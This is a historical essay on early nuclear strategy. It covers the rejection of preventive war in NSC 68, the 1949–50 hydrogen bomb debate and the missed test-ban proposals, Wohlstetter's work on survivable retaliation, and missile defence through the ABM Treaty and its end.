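The Soviet test of 1949 made preventive war a more urgent subject in Washington. Paul Nitze, the State Department's director of policy planning, led the drafting of the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, a review of American strategy that reached Truman in April 1950. *NSC 68* compared continuing existing policy, retreating to the Western Hemisphere, going to war soon, and rapidly building up the strength of the United States and its allies.

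Supporters of preventive war argued that Moscow was already at war with the free world and was holding back its full military force only because that suited it. Some added that democracies would probably mobilize only in the crisis of a war. Nitze's group called this "a powerful argument in the light of history" but said that the free world had to prove it wrong.

They objected first on military grounds. The United States could launch an effective offensive only with atomic weapons, and they estimated that such an attack would not make the Kremlin surrender. A committee of the Joint Chiefs had reported in May 1949 that even an atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. Soviet forces could still take most or all of Eurasia, and the long war that followed would cripple western Europe, which American policy was meant to protect.

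The other objections were moral and political. A surprise attack would be "repugnant to many Americans", who would feel responsible for it even if they supported the war. Many people, especially in western Europe, would doubt that the United States had tried every route to a peaceful settlement, so a satisfactory international order would be hard to build after victory. This was a strong reply to Russell, because he had justified the threat by the world order he expected it to create.

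In the National Security Council paper, Nitze's group also ruled out an ultimatum. They wrote that the United States was not prepared to threaten to use its atomic superiority to force the Soviet Union into acceptable agreements. They treated this as a fact about American policy and did not argue for it at length.

They allowed one exception to the rule against striking first. If a Soviet attack was under way or about to begin, the United States should strike back with full force, if possible before the attack landed. Strategists call this pre-emption. It differs from preventive war because it responds to an imminent attack, but a frightened government could easily mistake one for the other.

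Discussion of preventive war continued after these proposals were rejected. In August 1950, two months after the Korean War began, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews publicly advocated a war to compel peace, and the State Department disowned his remarks. The air force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, after he talked to a reporter about destroying the Soviet Union's atomic plants. Truman told the country on 1 September that the United States did not believe in preventive war.

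### Why the monopoly was hard to use

The military objection was even stronger in the first years after the war, when the American monopoly was most secure but the United States was least able to carry out Russell's threat. It had only about a dozen bombs in 1947, and the Strategic Air Command, formed in 1946 to deliver them, was still working out how to use them. By the time the arsenal was large, the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb.

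Target planners also knew too little about the Soviet Union. They relied heavily on captured German aerial photographs, which showed little of the country east of the Urals. Destroying atomic plants required knowing exactly where they were, and the Soviet government hid them in closed areas. Bombing cities would not have solved the problem, because the scientists and some of the plants might have survived, and the Soviet government would then have had a strong reason to build a bomb as fast as it could.

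The Soviet army was already in central Europe and could answer an atomic attack by advancing against much weaker forces. The American armed forces had shrunk from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947, because soldiers wanted to go home and their families wanted them back. Voters who had just demanded this would hardly have supported a new war against a recent ally that had not attacked them.

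Overconfidence about how long the monopoly would last also discouraged preventive war. An official who shared Groves's estimate had no reason to start a war in 1947. The advocates of force needed support from leaders who expected the monopoly to end soon, but those leaders, like Bush, were often the ones who cared most about reaching an agreement. By the time the Soviet test had convinced nearly everyone, an easy war was no longer possible.

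Nitze's group could also recommend a large military build-up instead of war. The United States could afford one, since it spent only about 6 percent of its national product on its armed forces in 1949. The Soviet Union was also still far behind in atomic weapons. War would have looked more attractive to a government that had no other way to use its lead.

### How a closing window could support opposite policies

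Bohr and Russell both believed that the American lead was temporary and should be used before it ended. Bohr therefore favored an early offer, and Russell an ultimatum. They disagreed about what would change Moscow's position, and the monopoly's short duration was not evidence for either view.

Nitze's group also warned of a deadline. Its National Security Council paper said that within four or five years the Soviet Union would be able to make a heavy surprise atomic attack. The group put the dangerous date at 1954 and wanted to delay it by building up American and allied strength in the meantime. The same kind of warning had now been used to argue for an agreement, an ultimatum and rearmament.

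Offering an agreement and threatening war would have had different consequences if the monopoly had already ended. On 3 September 1949 Russell published an article urging the West to insist on control, "even to the point of war, if necessary", while it still had the advantage. The Soviet Union had tested its first bomb five days earlier, though Truman did not announce this until later that month. An offer of agreement sent that week would have been late, but Moscow could still have considered it, whereas an ultimatum would have threatened war against a country that could already make the bomb.

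## The hydrogen bomb decision of 1949–1950

The Soviet test of August 1949 also raised the question of whether the United States should build a far more powerful weapon. A hydrogen bomb, which officials then called the Super, would fuse light nuclei, mainly those of deuterium, a form of hydrogen that is cheap to extract from water. Fusion starts only at enormous temperatures, so designers planned to use a fission bomb to ignite it. The physicist Edward Teller had promoted the idea since 1942, but few others had worked on it. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) reports that Teller and two other senior physicists together spent about eleven months on it from 1947 to 1949.

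After the Soviet test, several scientists and politicians demanded a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The question went to the US Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over the American bomb project in 1947 and was now chaired by Lilienthal. It was separate from the UN body of the same name. The commission asked its General Advisory Committee, nine scientists and engineers under Oppenheimer, for advice, and eight of them met in Washington from 28 to 30 October. They did not know whether the weapon would work or whether the Soviet Union was already building one.

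### The advisers' findings

The General Advisory Committee (1949) gave the Super a better than even chance of working within five years, but thought that only a test explosion could show whether it worked. Once designers had solved the ignition problem, they could make the bomb as large as they liked by adding deuterium. An aircraft might carry a bomb hundreds of times as powerful as existing ones, able to devastate hundreds of square miles, and a ship could carry a larger one.

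The advisers were less sure that the Super would be a good use of resources. One of them, the physicist Lee DuBridge, estimated the costs in December. The area a bomb destroys grows with the two-thirds power of its energy, so a thousand times the energy destroys only a hundred times the area. DuBridge thought thirty fission bombs would do as well as one Super against any realistic target. Each Super would use as much fissile material as four fission bombs, and making its tritium, a rarer form of hydrogen that helps ignition, would take up reactor time that could supply four more. After allowing for other costs, he reckoned the Super would be only two or three times cheaper per square mile destroyed.

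None of the eight endorsed a crash programme, but they wanted more fissile material, battlefield atomic weapons, and work on the "booster", a fission bomb strengthened with a little fusion fuel.

Members of the Atomic Energy Commission's General Advisory Committee disagreed about how firmly to renounce the hydrogen bomb, then called the Super. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wrote that it "should never be produced", because it might become a weapon of genocide. They thought an American programme would not deter the Soviet Union from starting its own, and that if the Soviets used a Super, the American stock of atomic bombs would be an adequate reply. They also thought the United States could set an example by holding back and put some limit on "the totality of war".

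The other two, the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, condemned the weapon just as strongly but did not want the United States to renounce it alone. They proposed that Truman tell the world it was wrong to start such a programme and invite other nations to join "a solemn pledge" not to develop or build such weapons.

The advisers reached these positions quickly. Nine days before the report, Oppenheimer had written to Conant that it would be folly to oppose exploring the weapon, and on the Saturday of the meeting Fermi and Rabi had leaned towards building it. Most of the eight had supported slow work on the Super since 1947, and Galison and Bernstein point out that they never explained the change. According to Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, Oppenheimer said at his 1954 security clearance hearing that the majority had not meant their opposition to be permanent and unqualified, but he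 conceded under questioning that their text opposed the programme itself and not just a crash effort.

### Why a pledge needed no inspectors

Fermi and Rabi thought their pledge could work "even without control machinery". The plans of 1946 had needed foreigners working inside the Soviet Union because peaceful and military atomic work overlapped. By contrast, *Development of a “Super” Bomb*, a memorandum Lilienthal (1949) sent to Truman, reports that all five members of the Atomic Energy Commission agreed that neither the Super's reaction nor its special materials had any apparent peacetime application. A ban on the Super would therefore not have restricted anyone's power industry.

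It would also have been fairly easy to check. A country could not be confident in a Super without testing it, and the commissioners believed they could detect the first Soviet test from outside the Soviet Union. They had good reason, since an American aircraft over the North Pacific had just picked up debris from a much smaller explosion. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the United States needed almost no inspection, so Moscow would have had no secrets to protect from inspectors. The quarrel over stages would not have arisen in the same form, because neither side had a Super to give up.

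Fermi and Rabi thought American atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate if the Soviet Union broke the pledge. The United States had 170 of them in 1949 by the official count. But the Soviet Union had only just tested its first bomb and could not have answered an American violation in the same way. A ban on the Super would have left it behind in atomic bombs, the only nuclear weapons still allowed, which gave Stalin a reason to refuse.

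The pledge had two other weaknesses. Outside detection would reveal a test but not the years of design work before it, so a state could prepare in secret and then break out quickly. Fermi and Rabi also did not define the line between permitted and banned weapons. The booster that their committee favoured used some fusion, and a designer could increase the fusion fuel step by step until the weapon was hard to tell from a Super.

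### The case for building it

Teller wrote to colleagues at Los Alamos that if the Soviet Union demonstrated a Super first, "our situation will be hopeless". Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez, physicists at Berkeley, told members of Congress that the Soviets had every incentive to concentrate on the Super because they would struggle to match the Americans in ordinary atomic bombs. Lawrence and Alvarez had no evidence that the Soviets were doing so. They named the physicist Pyotr Kapitsa as a likely leader of the work, but he had fallen out with Beria and lost his posts in 1946.

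Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, accepted that the weapon was horrible but thought this was irrelevant to the choice. In his *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, he argued that the United States had to be "as completely armed as any possible enemy" and should not unilaterally give up a weapon that an enemy could be expected to have. He doubted that a government of atheists would hold back on moral grounds. Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, denied that there was a moral line to cross. He asked how a thousand square miles scorched by one Super differed from the same area destroyed by 143 fission bombs.

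The Joint Chiefs of Staff told the defense secretary in November that it would be "intolerable" if only the Soviet Union had the hydrogen bomb. In January they added that the bomb could deter war and reassure allies, and that finding out whether it worked would cost an affordable 100 to 200 million dollars. They said little about how they would use it. General Omar Bradley, their chairman, had told the advisers at their October meeting that its main value was psychological.

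Most of these arguments were stronger against the majority's proposal than against the pledge. Karl Compton, who chaired the Pentagon's research board, told Truman it was foolish to forgo the weapon without inspection, but Fermi and Rabi had suggested a substitute for inspection. Acheson, by then secretary of state, asked how anyone could persuade a paranoid adversary to disarm by example. Under the pledge, the United States would be free to build the weapon if Moscow refused or cheated, so the plan did not rely on example.

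The five commissioners split three to two against developing the weapon. Even the two in favor, Gordon Dean and Strauss, recommended first approaching the Soviet government in secret about controlling weapons of mass destruction. They would develop the weapon only if this failed or seemed impossible to attempt soon. Henry Smyth, a physicist in the majority, wrote that the Soviet bomb had made the Baruch Plan "outmoded" and that new negotiations were worth trying even if they failed. In all, three of the five commissioners and two of the eight advisers wanted some kind of approach to other governments, but they never united behind one proposal.

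### Truman's decision

Truman asked Acheson, Lilienthal and Louis Johnson, the secretary of defense, to advise him. They met only twice, partly because Acheson and Johnson distrusted each other. On 31 January 1950 they recommended to Truman that work go ahead at least as far as a test, though Lilienthal agreed reluctantly. Truman approved the recommendation in seven minutes. He then announced that work would continue on all atomic weapons, "including the so-called hydrogen or super bomb".

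Galison and Bernstein call the decision virtually inevitable, given Truman's inclinations, his respect for Acheson and his worry about Congress. The public approved of it by 73 percent to 18. Yet in the same poll, 48 percent wanted to build the bomb at once and 45 percent preferred to seek an agreement with Moscow first, and by March, 68 percent favoured trying for international control first. Most people expected such an attempt to fail, and Truman never made one.

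In March 1950 Truman secretly ordered preparations for production. He had just learned that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had attended a 1946 conference on the Super, an early hydrogen bomb design, was a Soviet spy. But nobody yet knew how to build the weapon. In August, Los Alamos' *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* (1950) still left open whether any fusion weapon was "feasible or economically sensible". Calculations by Fermi and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam suggested that the fusion reaction would die out, and Gordon Dean of the Atomic Energy Commission warned Congress that one hydrogen bomb might use as much material as 100 or 150 ordinary atomic bombs.

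Early in 1951 Ulam and Teller found a different design, which uses X-rays from the fission bomb to compress the fusion fuel rather than to heat it. The design both sides had argued about in 1949 would probably never have worked. DuBridge's costs did not apply to the new one, which was comparatively cheap. Oppenheimer called it "technically sweet" and dropped his opposition.

### The attempt to postpone the first test

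In 1952 the State Department asked a panel of consultants for ideas on disarmament. The *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) list Oppenheimer, Bush, Allen Dulles of the CIA, John Dickey of Dartmouth College and Joseph Johnson of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. By then the United States had scheduled its first full thermonuclear test for 1 November, three days before a presidential election.

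Bush urged Acheson to postpone the test. He thought a new president should make such a large decision, and that the test would end the chance of the one simple agreement still possible, a ban on further tests of this kind. Like Fermi and Rabi, he expected such a ban to be self-enforcing, because everyone would soon know of a violation. The panel made a similar case in a memorandum that autumn. Its members were nervous about writing anything at all. On 2 September Dulles told Acheson that they feared a leak to the press, according to a record in the Truman Library (1952).

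The officials who answered the panel had other concerns. In *Agreed Concepts Regarding Atomic Weapons* (1952), published in Foreign Relations of the United States, the State Department saw no necessary connection between the election and the panel's work, and was pleased with its "unusually favorable position" against the Soviet Union in the UN talks. Secretary of Defense Robert Lovett wanted his colleagues to drop the idea of postponing the test and destroy any papers about it. Truman privately preferred to hold the test after the election, but he did not order a delay.

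A short postponement would have done little harm. The first device weighed about 80 tons and could not serve as a weapon, and planners expected to need another eighteen months to put hydrogen bombs in the stockpile. Even a six-month delay would have put the American test in May 1953, three months before the first Soviet one. An indefinite delay was riskier because its outcome depended on how Moscow responded.

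| Date | Country | Yield | What the test showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 1952 | United States | 10.4 megatons | The Teller–Ulam design worked, in a device too heavy to deliver |
| 12 August 1953 | Soviet Union | 0.4 megatons | A bomb with layers of fusion fuel, small enough for an aircraft |
| 1 March 1954 | United States | 15 megatons | A design that led to deliverable weapons |
| 22 November 1955 | Soviet Union | 1.6 megatons | A Soviet design like Teller and Ulam's, dropped from an aircraft |

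### Whether Moscow would have held back

Andrei Sakharov, whose layered design the Soviet Union tested in 1953, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin and Beria already understood the weapon's potential and that nothing would have dissuaded them. He believed they would have taken American restraint for a trick or for weakness, and exploited it. He later became the country's best-known dissident, so he had no motive to flatter them. The dates partly support his account. Sakharov joined a group working on fusion weapons in 1948, before the American debate began, but the Soviet government ordered the layered bomb on 26 February 1950, less than four weeks after Truman's announcement, which may have hurried the decision.

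Sakharov's testimony is strong evidence against the majority's plan, because it indicates that an unconditional American renunciation would probably have changed nothing in Moscow. It is weaker evidence against a ban on tests. Sakharov was a young physicist in 1950 and had no part in Stalin's diplomacy. Unlike unilateral restraint, a ban would have raised the question of whether a Soviet test was worth an American programme in reply. Stalin died in March 1953, five months before the Soviet test, and nobody knows what his successors would have done if a ban had been in force.

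The harm a Soviet violation could do matters as much as its likelihood. Herbert York, a physicist who had directed the weapons laboratory at Livermore, judged in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the advisers had been basically correct. He thought the United States could have waited for a Soviet test and still caught up in time. The dates make this plausible. Teller and Ulam proposed their design in March 1951, and the Americans tested it twenty months later. Had they started the same work after the Soviet test of August 1953, they would have finished around April 1955, seven months before the Soviet Union tested a comparable bomb. In the meantime they would have had more than a thousand fission bombs, and in November 1952 they tested one of 500 kilotons, slightly more powerful than the Soviet device of 1953.

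This calculation assumes that the Americans would already have had the design. But they found it during the programme that the pledge would have stopped, and without that work they might have been years behind. A pledge banning only tests, as Bush suggested, would have avoided much of this danger by letting theoretical work continue.

Bernstein returned to the 1952 proposal in an article whose subtitle asks whether it was a missed opportunity to stop the hydrogen bomb. The doubt is justified, because Moscow would probably have refused or cheated while Stalin lived. But Washington would have lost little by asking, even if Moscow had refused. *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Polenberg 2002) records Fermi's testimony at the 1954 hearing that, at the time of the debate, he thought one should try to "outlaw the thing before it was born". In 1963 the Soviet Union did accept a treaty that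 relied on detection from outside, when it agreed with the United States and Britain to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water. By then the United States and the Soviet Union both had hydrogen bombs and could go on improving them through underground tests.

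## How retaliation was made secure, 1954–1972

Brodie had argued in 1946 that retaliation would deter an attack only if the retaliatory force could survive one. The hydrogen bomb made survival much harder, because a single weapon could destroy an air base and every aircraft on it. In the early 1950s the United States kept nearly all its nuclear striking power in bombers on a few dozen bases, and a much smaller Soviet force might soon be able to destroy most of the bombers on the ground. American planners spent the rest of the decade looking for ways to prevent this.

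### The bomber-base study

RAND, a California research institute that worked mainly for the US Air Force, began to study the problem in the summer of 1951, after the Air Staff asked how effective the bombers would be under atomic attack. Albert Wohlstetter, a mathematical logician, led the study. General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force's chief of staff, asked for faster work in 1952. The researchers finished the first phase in 1953 and briefed Air Force commands on it widely.

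*Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954) started from the force that the US Air Force had planned for 1956, which consisted mainly of about 1,600 B-47 medium bombers. These could strike targets up to 1,750 nautical miles from their bases and return, but Soviet industrial targets were between 3,300 and more than 6,000 nautical miles from bases in the United States. The plan was therefore to keep most of the bombers on thirty American bases in peacetime and move them to about seventy overseas bases when war began. This put the bombers within range of their targets, but also close to Soviet airfields just when the Soviet Union had most reason to attack them. Wohlstetter and colleagues expected most of the force to suffer serious damage on the ground.

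They considered better defences for the overseas bases, which would help but still leave the bombers there more vulnerable than any force operating from the United States. They also considered flying the bombers the whole way from home, with tankers refuelling them in the air. The bombers would be safer on the ground, but the plan would cost so much that the force would lose much of its striking power. The shortest routes from the United States also approach the Soviet Union from the north, so Soviet fighters could have concentrated there.

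Wohlstetter and colleagues preferred to keep the bombers in the United States and land them overseas only to refuel, so that each aircraft would spend little time on an exposed base. At home, crews would fly the bombers away when radar detected an attack, which required earlier warning and faster evacuation. The researchers judged that this system could destroy more targets than any other they had compared. Planners who looked only at the cost of reaching Soviet targets would have preferred forward bases, which were closest, but the RAND researchers also counted the bombers that an attack would destroy before takeoff.

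The 1954 report says that recent air force plans had adopted refuelling bases for some medium bombers, so the study reinforced a change that had already begun.

The new plan still depended on warning. In February 1954, Wohlstetter and Hoffman wrote in *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* that the defences planned for the 1950s would be "entirely ineffective" against an intercontinental ballistic missile, which would arrive with almost no warning. They thought the Soviet Union might have one by the end of the decade. RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950s and 1960s* (1956) recommended fifty interdependent measures to give the bombers more warning, help more of them escape and speed their recovery after an attack. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested its first intercontinental missile, and in October it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik.

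### Why having the bomb was not enough

Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, argued that mutual deterrence was far from automatic. *Foreign Affairs* published a version of the essay in January 1959. Many people thought at the time that hydrogen bombs on both sides had already made a great war almost impossible. Oppenheimer had compared the two powers to scorpions in a bottle, each able to kill the other only at the risk of its own life.

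Wohlstetter distinguished the ability to strike first from the ability to strike second. A large bomber force might be very dangerous if it attacked first but nearly useless after an enemy attack, because one old atomic bomb could destroy many modern aircraft and missiles on the ground. Deterrence therefore depended on how many of a country's weapons would still work after an attack, not on matching the enemy's weapons one for one.

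Wohlstetter thought that if neither side's force could survive an attack, the situation would resemble a gun duel in a Western, in which whoever waits may lose the only chance to fire. Schelling later described the same danger in a race to rearm, but in Wohlstetter's case the weapons are already ready to use.

Surviving an attack was only one of six hurdles that Wohlstetter listed for a retaliatory force. The force also had to operate in peacetime at a bearable cost and without too many accidents, receive an order to retaliate, reach enemy territory with enough fuel, get past the air defences, and destroy its targets despite shelters and evacuation. Solving one problem could make another harder. Submarines were good at surviving but hard to reach by radio, and small missiles were easier to hide but carried fewer decoys to confuse enemy defences.

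He criticized other writers for assuming that the Soviet Union would attack in whatever way gave the Americans most warning. He also showed how secrecy could mislead a careful analyst. In 1956 Blackett had calculated that missiles posed little threat to bomber bases, partly because he doubted that a hydrogen bomb could be made small enough for an intercontinental missile. Weapons designers had solved that problem, but the public did not know.

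Wohlstetter also questioned how much damage would deter an attack. The Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and recovered well. If its leaders feared a disastrous defeat or an American attack, they might accept limited retaliation as the smaller risk. Brodie had lacked evidence on this in 1946, and Wohlstetter had little more, but his comparison with the war suggested that a few surviving bombs might not be enough.

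His warning described what might go wrong in the 1960s better than it described the Soviet force of the time. In September 1961 American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 intercontinental missile launchers. The Americans still needed to act early, because new bases and missiles took years to build.

The foreword to Air & Space Forces Magazine's 1959 reprint of Wohlstetter's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* concluded that deterrent strength must be "overwhelming — not marginal", although Wohlstetter had argued that numbers alone would not protect the force.

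### Counting the survivors

A simple formula shows why protection matters so much. Suppose a country has N weapons and an attacker aims k warheads at each. Each warhead has a probability p of destroying its target, after allowing for the chance that it breaks down or misses. The weapon survives one warhead with probability 1 − p. If the warheads succeed or fail independently, it survives all of them with probability (1 − p)^k. The expected number of surviving weapons is therefore:

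N(1 − p)^k

When several weapons share a base, k is the number of warheads aimed at the base, because each warhead threatens every weapon there. The table applies the formula to four forces of roughly realistic size, using invented probabilities.

| Force before the attack | Attack | p | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 bombers on 30 bases | 2 warheads per base, 60 in all | 0.8 | 64 bombers |
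| 1,000 missiles in separate silos | 2 warheads per silo, 2,000 in all | 0.8 | 40 missiles |
| 1,000 missiles in separate silos, against less accurate warheads | 2 warheads per silo, 2,000 in all | 0.3 | 490 missiles |
| 320 missiles on 20 submarines at sea | One attempt to sink each submarine | 0.05 | 304 missiles |

The attacker needs sixty warheads to destroy about 1,536 bombers, or roughly 26 bombers per warhead. Against silos it needs about two warheads for each missile destroyed, even when the warheads are accurate. Wohlstetter estimated that a squadron of heavy bombers and its tankers might cost half a billion dollars over five years, and that a missile costing 16 million dollars might destroy it. After allowing for missiles that failed or missed, he put the attacker's advantage at ten to one or better.

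An attacker can also destroy the entire force even when the expected number of surviving weapons is above zero. Each of the thirty bases in the example has a 4 percent chance of surviving, so the attacker has about a 29 percent chance of destroying them all. If a thousand separate silos each had the same chance of surviving, some missiles would almost certainly remain, because they would not be lost fifty at a time.

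Large numbers of warheads can overwhelm very strong shelters. Wohlstetter discussed a journalist's claim that ten obsolete bombers with hydrogen bombs would deter an enemy who had 10,000 missiles. Even if each bomber had its own site and a shelter that could withstand almost anything outside a bomb's crater, the enemy could fire a thousand missiles at each. He estimated that each bomber would have about one chance in a million of surviving. A 1.4 percent chance of a single missile destroying a shelter is enough to give that result.

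Extra warheads are useless against a hidden submarine because the attacker doesn't know where to aim them. Suppose a submarine could be anywhere in 5 million square kilometres of ocean and a warhead would sink it from five kilometres away. The attacker would need about 64,000 warheads to cover the area. Even with a 50% chance of finding and sinking each of twenty submarines, the attacker would have only about one chance in a million of sinking them all.

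The country then has to compare the number of survivors with the number it needs for retaliation, which the formula cannot provide. In 1968 the US Department of Defense, under Robert McNamara, estimated that 400 one-megaton warheads on Soviet cities would kill about 30 percent of the population and destroy about three-quarters of industry. Another 400 would destroy hardly any more industry, which fits Brodie's argument that there is a limit to how many weapons are useful. But nobody knew whether deterring Soviet leaders required the threat of that much damage or far less.

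The 64 surviving bombers must also meet Wohlstetter's other requirements. If 80 percent receive the order, 70 percent of those have enough fuel and half of those get past the air defences, only about eighteen reach their targets.

### Alert bombers, silos and submarines

The first remedies were meant to protect the bombers. The Strategic Air Command split many of its large heavy-bomber wings into smaller units on separate bases, so an attacker needed more warheads to destroy them. Wohlstetter pointed out that dispersal alone could not solve the problem, because an extra base cost the defender far more than an extra warhead cost the attacker.

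The command also kept about a third of its bombers armed and ready to take off within fifteen minutes, roughly as much warning as new radars would give of a missile attack. The crews could take off on an uncertain alarm because they had orders to turn back unless told to continue. Missiles could not be recalled after launch, so a government needed either much stronger evidence before launching them or missiles that could survive an attack and be launched afterward.

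Bombers already in the air were safe from attacks on their bases. Wohlstetter calculated from congressional testimony that American bombers flew an average of 31 hours a month in 1956, about 4 percent of the time, and often without bombs. Some people believed that a third of the force was aloft at any time, but keeping that many in the air would have cost far too much. During much of the 1960s the command kept a few armed B-52s in the air, at times about a dozen. It ended the practice in 1968 after one crashed in Greenland with hydrogen bombs on board.

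Wohlstetter thought poorly of the Thor and Jupiter missiles that the United States was preparing to station in Europe. They used liquid oxygen, which crews could not leave in them for long, and newspapers reported that the missiles would have no bomb-resistant shelters. The Soviet Union could deliver 50 to 100 times as much explosive power to nearby bases as to the United States, more accurately and with less warning. Exposed missiles so close to the Soviet Union might also look like preparations for a first strike, since they were far more useful for attacking first than for retaliating.

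The Minuteman missile avoided some of these problems. It burned solid fuel, so crews could keep it ready for months and launch it quickly. Engineers put each missile in its own underground concrete silo, several kilometres from the next, so that one warhead could not destroy two. The first Minutemen went on alert in October 1962, and by 1967 the United States had a thousand of them. As long as Soviet missiles were inaccurate, an attack on the silos would have used more weapons than it destroyed.

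The submarine *George Washington* left Charleston, South Carolina, on 15 November 1960 on the first patrol with Polaris missiles. It carried sixteen missiles, each with a range of about 2,200 kilometres, and stayed at sea for more than two months. The navy had 41 missile submarines by 1967. Wohlstetter had expected them to be hard to destroy but worried about jammed radio links and about warheads too small and inaccurate to hurt a country with good shelters. He estimated that five half-megaton weapons could kill half the people in an unsheltered city of 900,000, but that it would take about sixty if the city had strong shelters. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union built enough shelters for this to matter much.

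The inaccuracy of submarine missiles was also an advantage, because missiles that could destroy cities but not silos suited retaliation much better than a disarming first strike. The Soviet Union built up its own silos and modern missile submarines in the second half of the 1960s. Until then, the United States may have been able to destroy most of the Soviet force in a surprise attack, so the two sides did not both have a secure second strike until about twenty years after Brodie described one.

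### Two meanings of the offense-defense balance

Whether the bomb favoured attack depends on what the attack is meant to achieve. A government trying to protect its cities is at an enormous disadvantage, as Truman, Attlee and King recognized in 1945 and Brodie argued from the V-1 raids.

Strategists who study the offense-defense balance usually ask instead whether a state can gain by attacking. *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, by Glaser and Kaufmann, defines the balance as the ratio of the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory to the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If a defender spends 10 billion dollars and an attacker would need to spend 30 billion to defeat it, the ratio is three, which favours the defender.

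Secure retaliation makes conquest far more damaging to the attacker. An attacker might defeat the defender's army but would still lose its own cities, however much it spent on tanks. Nuclear weapons can therefore make a country fairly easy to defend, even though its cities are nearly impossible to shield. Two rivals can also both be secure, because each needs only enough protected weapons to retaliate. If one builds more missiles, the other can often restore its position by protecting its weapons better, which costs less than the new missiles.

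Deterrence also reverses the usual meaning of offensive and defensive weapons. A missile that can only destroy cities does not help its owner start a war, because the owner's cities remain exposed to retaliation. A shield over those cities might help by reducing that exposure. Accurate missiles in silos can be used to retaliate or to attack the other side's silos, so a government that buys them for safety can frighten its rival.

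The argument works best for a country's own territory, which it would obviously fight to keep, and is less reliable for allies. Wohlstetter wrote that Europeans had begun to doubt that the Americans would risk their own cities to answer an attack on Europe alone. He wanted stronger conventional forces because he thought the threat of all-out retaliation could not stop smaller wars.

### How missile defences could upset the balance

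Suppose each side has 2,000 warheads and one builds a defence that can stop 250. The defence would be almost useless against an all-out first strike, since 1,750 warheads would still arrive. But if its owner struck first and destroyed all but 300 of the enemy's warheads, only 50 would get through in reply. The defence might therefore help shield an attacker from retaliation, even though it was too weak to protect a country that waited. The other side would have reason to build more missiles, or to fire early in a crisis before losing them.

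There was a serious case for defending the population, because deterrence could fail through accident or misjudgement and a defence might then save many lives. Wohlstetter accepted that no defence could keep cities safe from a well-planned surprise attack, but thought defensive measures and counterattacks might raise the number of American survivors of a poorly organized one from 50 million to 120 million. In 1969 he testified to the Senate in favour of a system to defend missile silos. This was consistent with his earlier argument, since defending silos would preserve the ability to retaliate without protecting the population.

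The Soviet Union began building a missile defence around Moscow in the 1960s. When President Lyndon Johnson met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in June 1967, McNamara tried to persuade Kosygin to accept limits on missile defences, but Kosygin thought it strange to restrict weapons that saved lives. That September McNamara announced a limited American system aimed at China. In 1969 President Richard Nixon changed its purpose to protecting American missile silos, and the Senate approved the new plan by a single vote.

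The Americans also answered Soviet defences by putting several warheads on one missile, each able to hit a different target, and deployed the first such missiles in 1970. These could overwhelm a defence, but they also removed much of the protection that silos provided. An attacker with a thousand missiles, each carrying three warheads, could aim two warheads at each of a thousand enemy silos using 667 missiles. If each warhead had an 80 percent chance of destroying its target, the attack would destroy about 960 missiles and leave the attacker with a third of its own.

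Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in Moscow on 26 May 1972. Each country promised not to build a nationwide missile defence. Each could have two sites, one around its capital and one at a missile field, with no more than 100 interceptors at each site. The treaty banned developing, testing or deploying systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land launchers. A 1974 protocol cut the limit to one site each. The Soviet Union kept its defence around Moscow, and the United States closed its only site, in North Dakota, in 1976, within months of completing it.

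The two governments checked compliance from outside, with satellites and other means, and each promised not to interfere with the other's observation. This was possible because the large radars that a nationwide defence needed were visible and took years to build. As with the test ban that Bush had suggested in 1952, neither side had to admit foreign inspectors. Cheating also offered little gain, because hundreds of missiles at sea would survive a surprise attack and a violator could not build a good national defence quickly.

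Wohlstetter had foreseen this connection in 1958. He argued that the number of weapons a violator had to hide to gain a decisive advantage would depend largely on the size and protection of each country's retaliatory force, so better-protected forces would make an arms agreement easier to monitor. Under the total ban proposed in 1946, a few hidden bombs could have been decisive. In the nuclear rivalry, secure arsenals helped make an agreement possible, and that agreement then helped protect them.

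This was pluralistic security, since each state still held its own weapons, but each had promised to leave most of its people undefended. Donald Brennan, an American strategist who favoured missile defence, popularized the abbreviation MAD, for mutual assured destruction, to ridicule the idea. A companion agreement froze the number of missile launchers for five years but did not limit the warheads on each missile, so both countries kept adding warheads.

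### From the end of the treaty to the end of New START

President George W. Bush announced in December 2001 that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, giving the six months' notice the treaty required. He wanted a defence against a small attack by a country such as North Korea. The withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002, and the next day Russia renounced an agreement on multiple-warhead missiles that had never taken effect. The United States later put 44 long-range interceptors in Alaska and California, too few to stop a large Russian retaliation. In 2018 President Vladimir Putin presented new Russian weapons, including a manoeuvring glide vehicle and a nuclear-powered cruise missile, as a reply to the American withdrawal.

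At the same time, American missiles were becoming better at destroying silos. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2006 that the United States might be able to destroy Russia's long-range nuclear forces in a surprise attack. In 2017 they estimated that a submarine warhead's chance of destroying a hardened silo had risen from about 9 percent in 1985 to about 80 percent for the most powerful type. Two warheads aimed at each of 100 silos would leave, on average, about 83 intact at the lower rate and 4 at the higher one. They also argued that better sensors were making mobile missiles and submarines easier to find.

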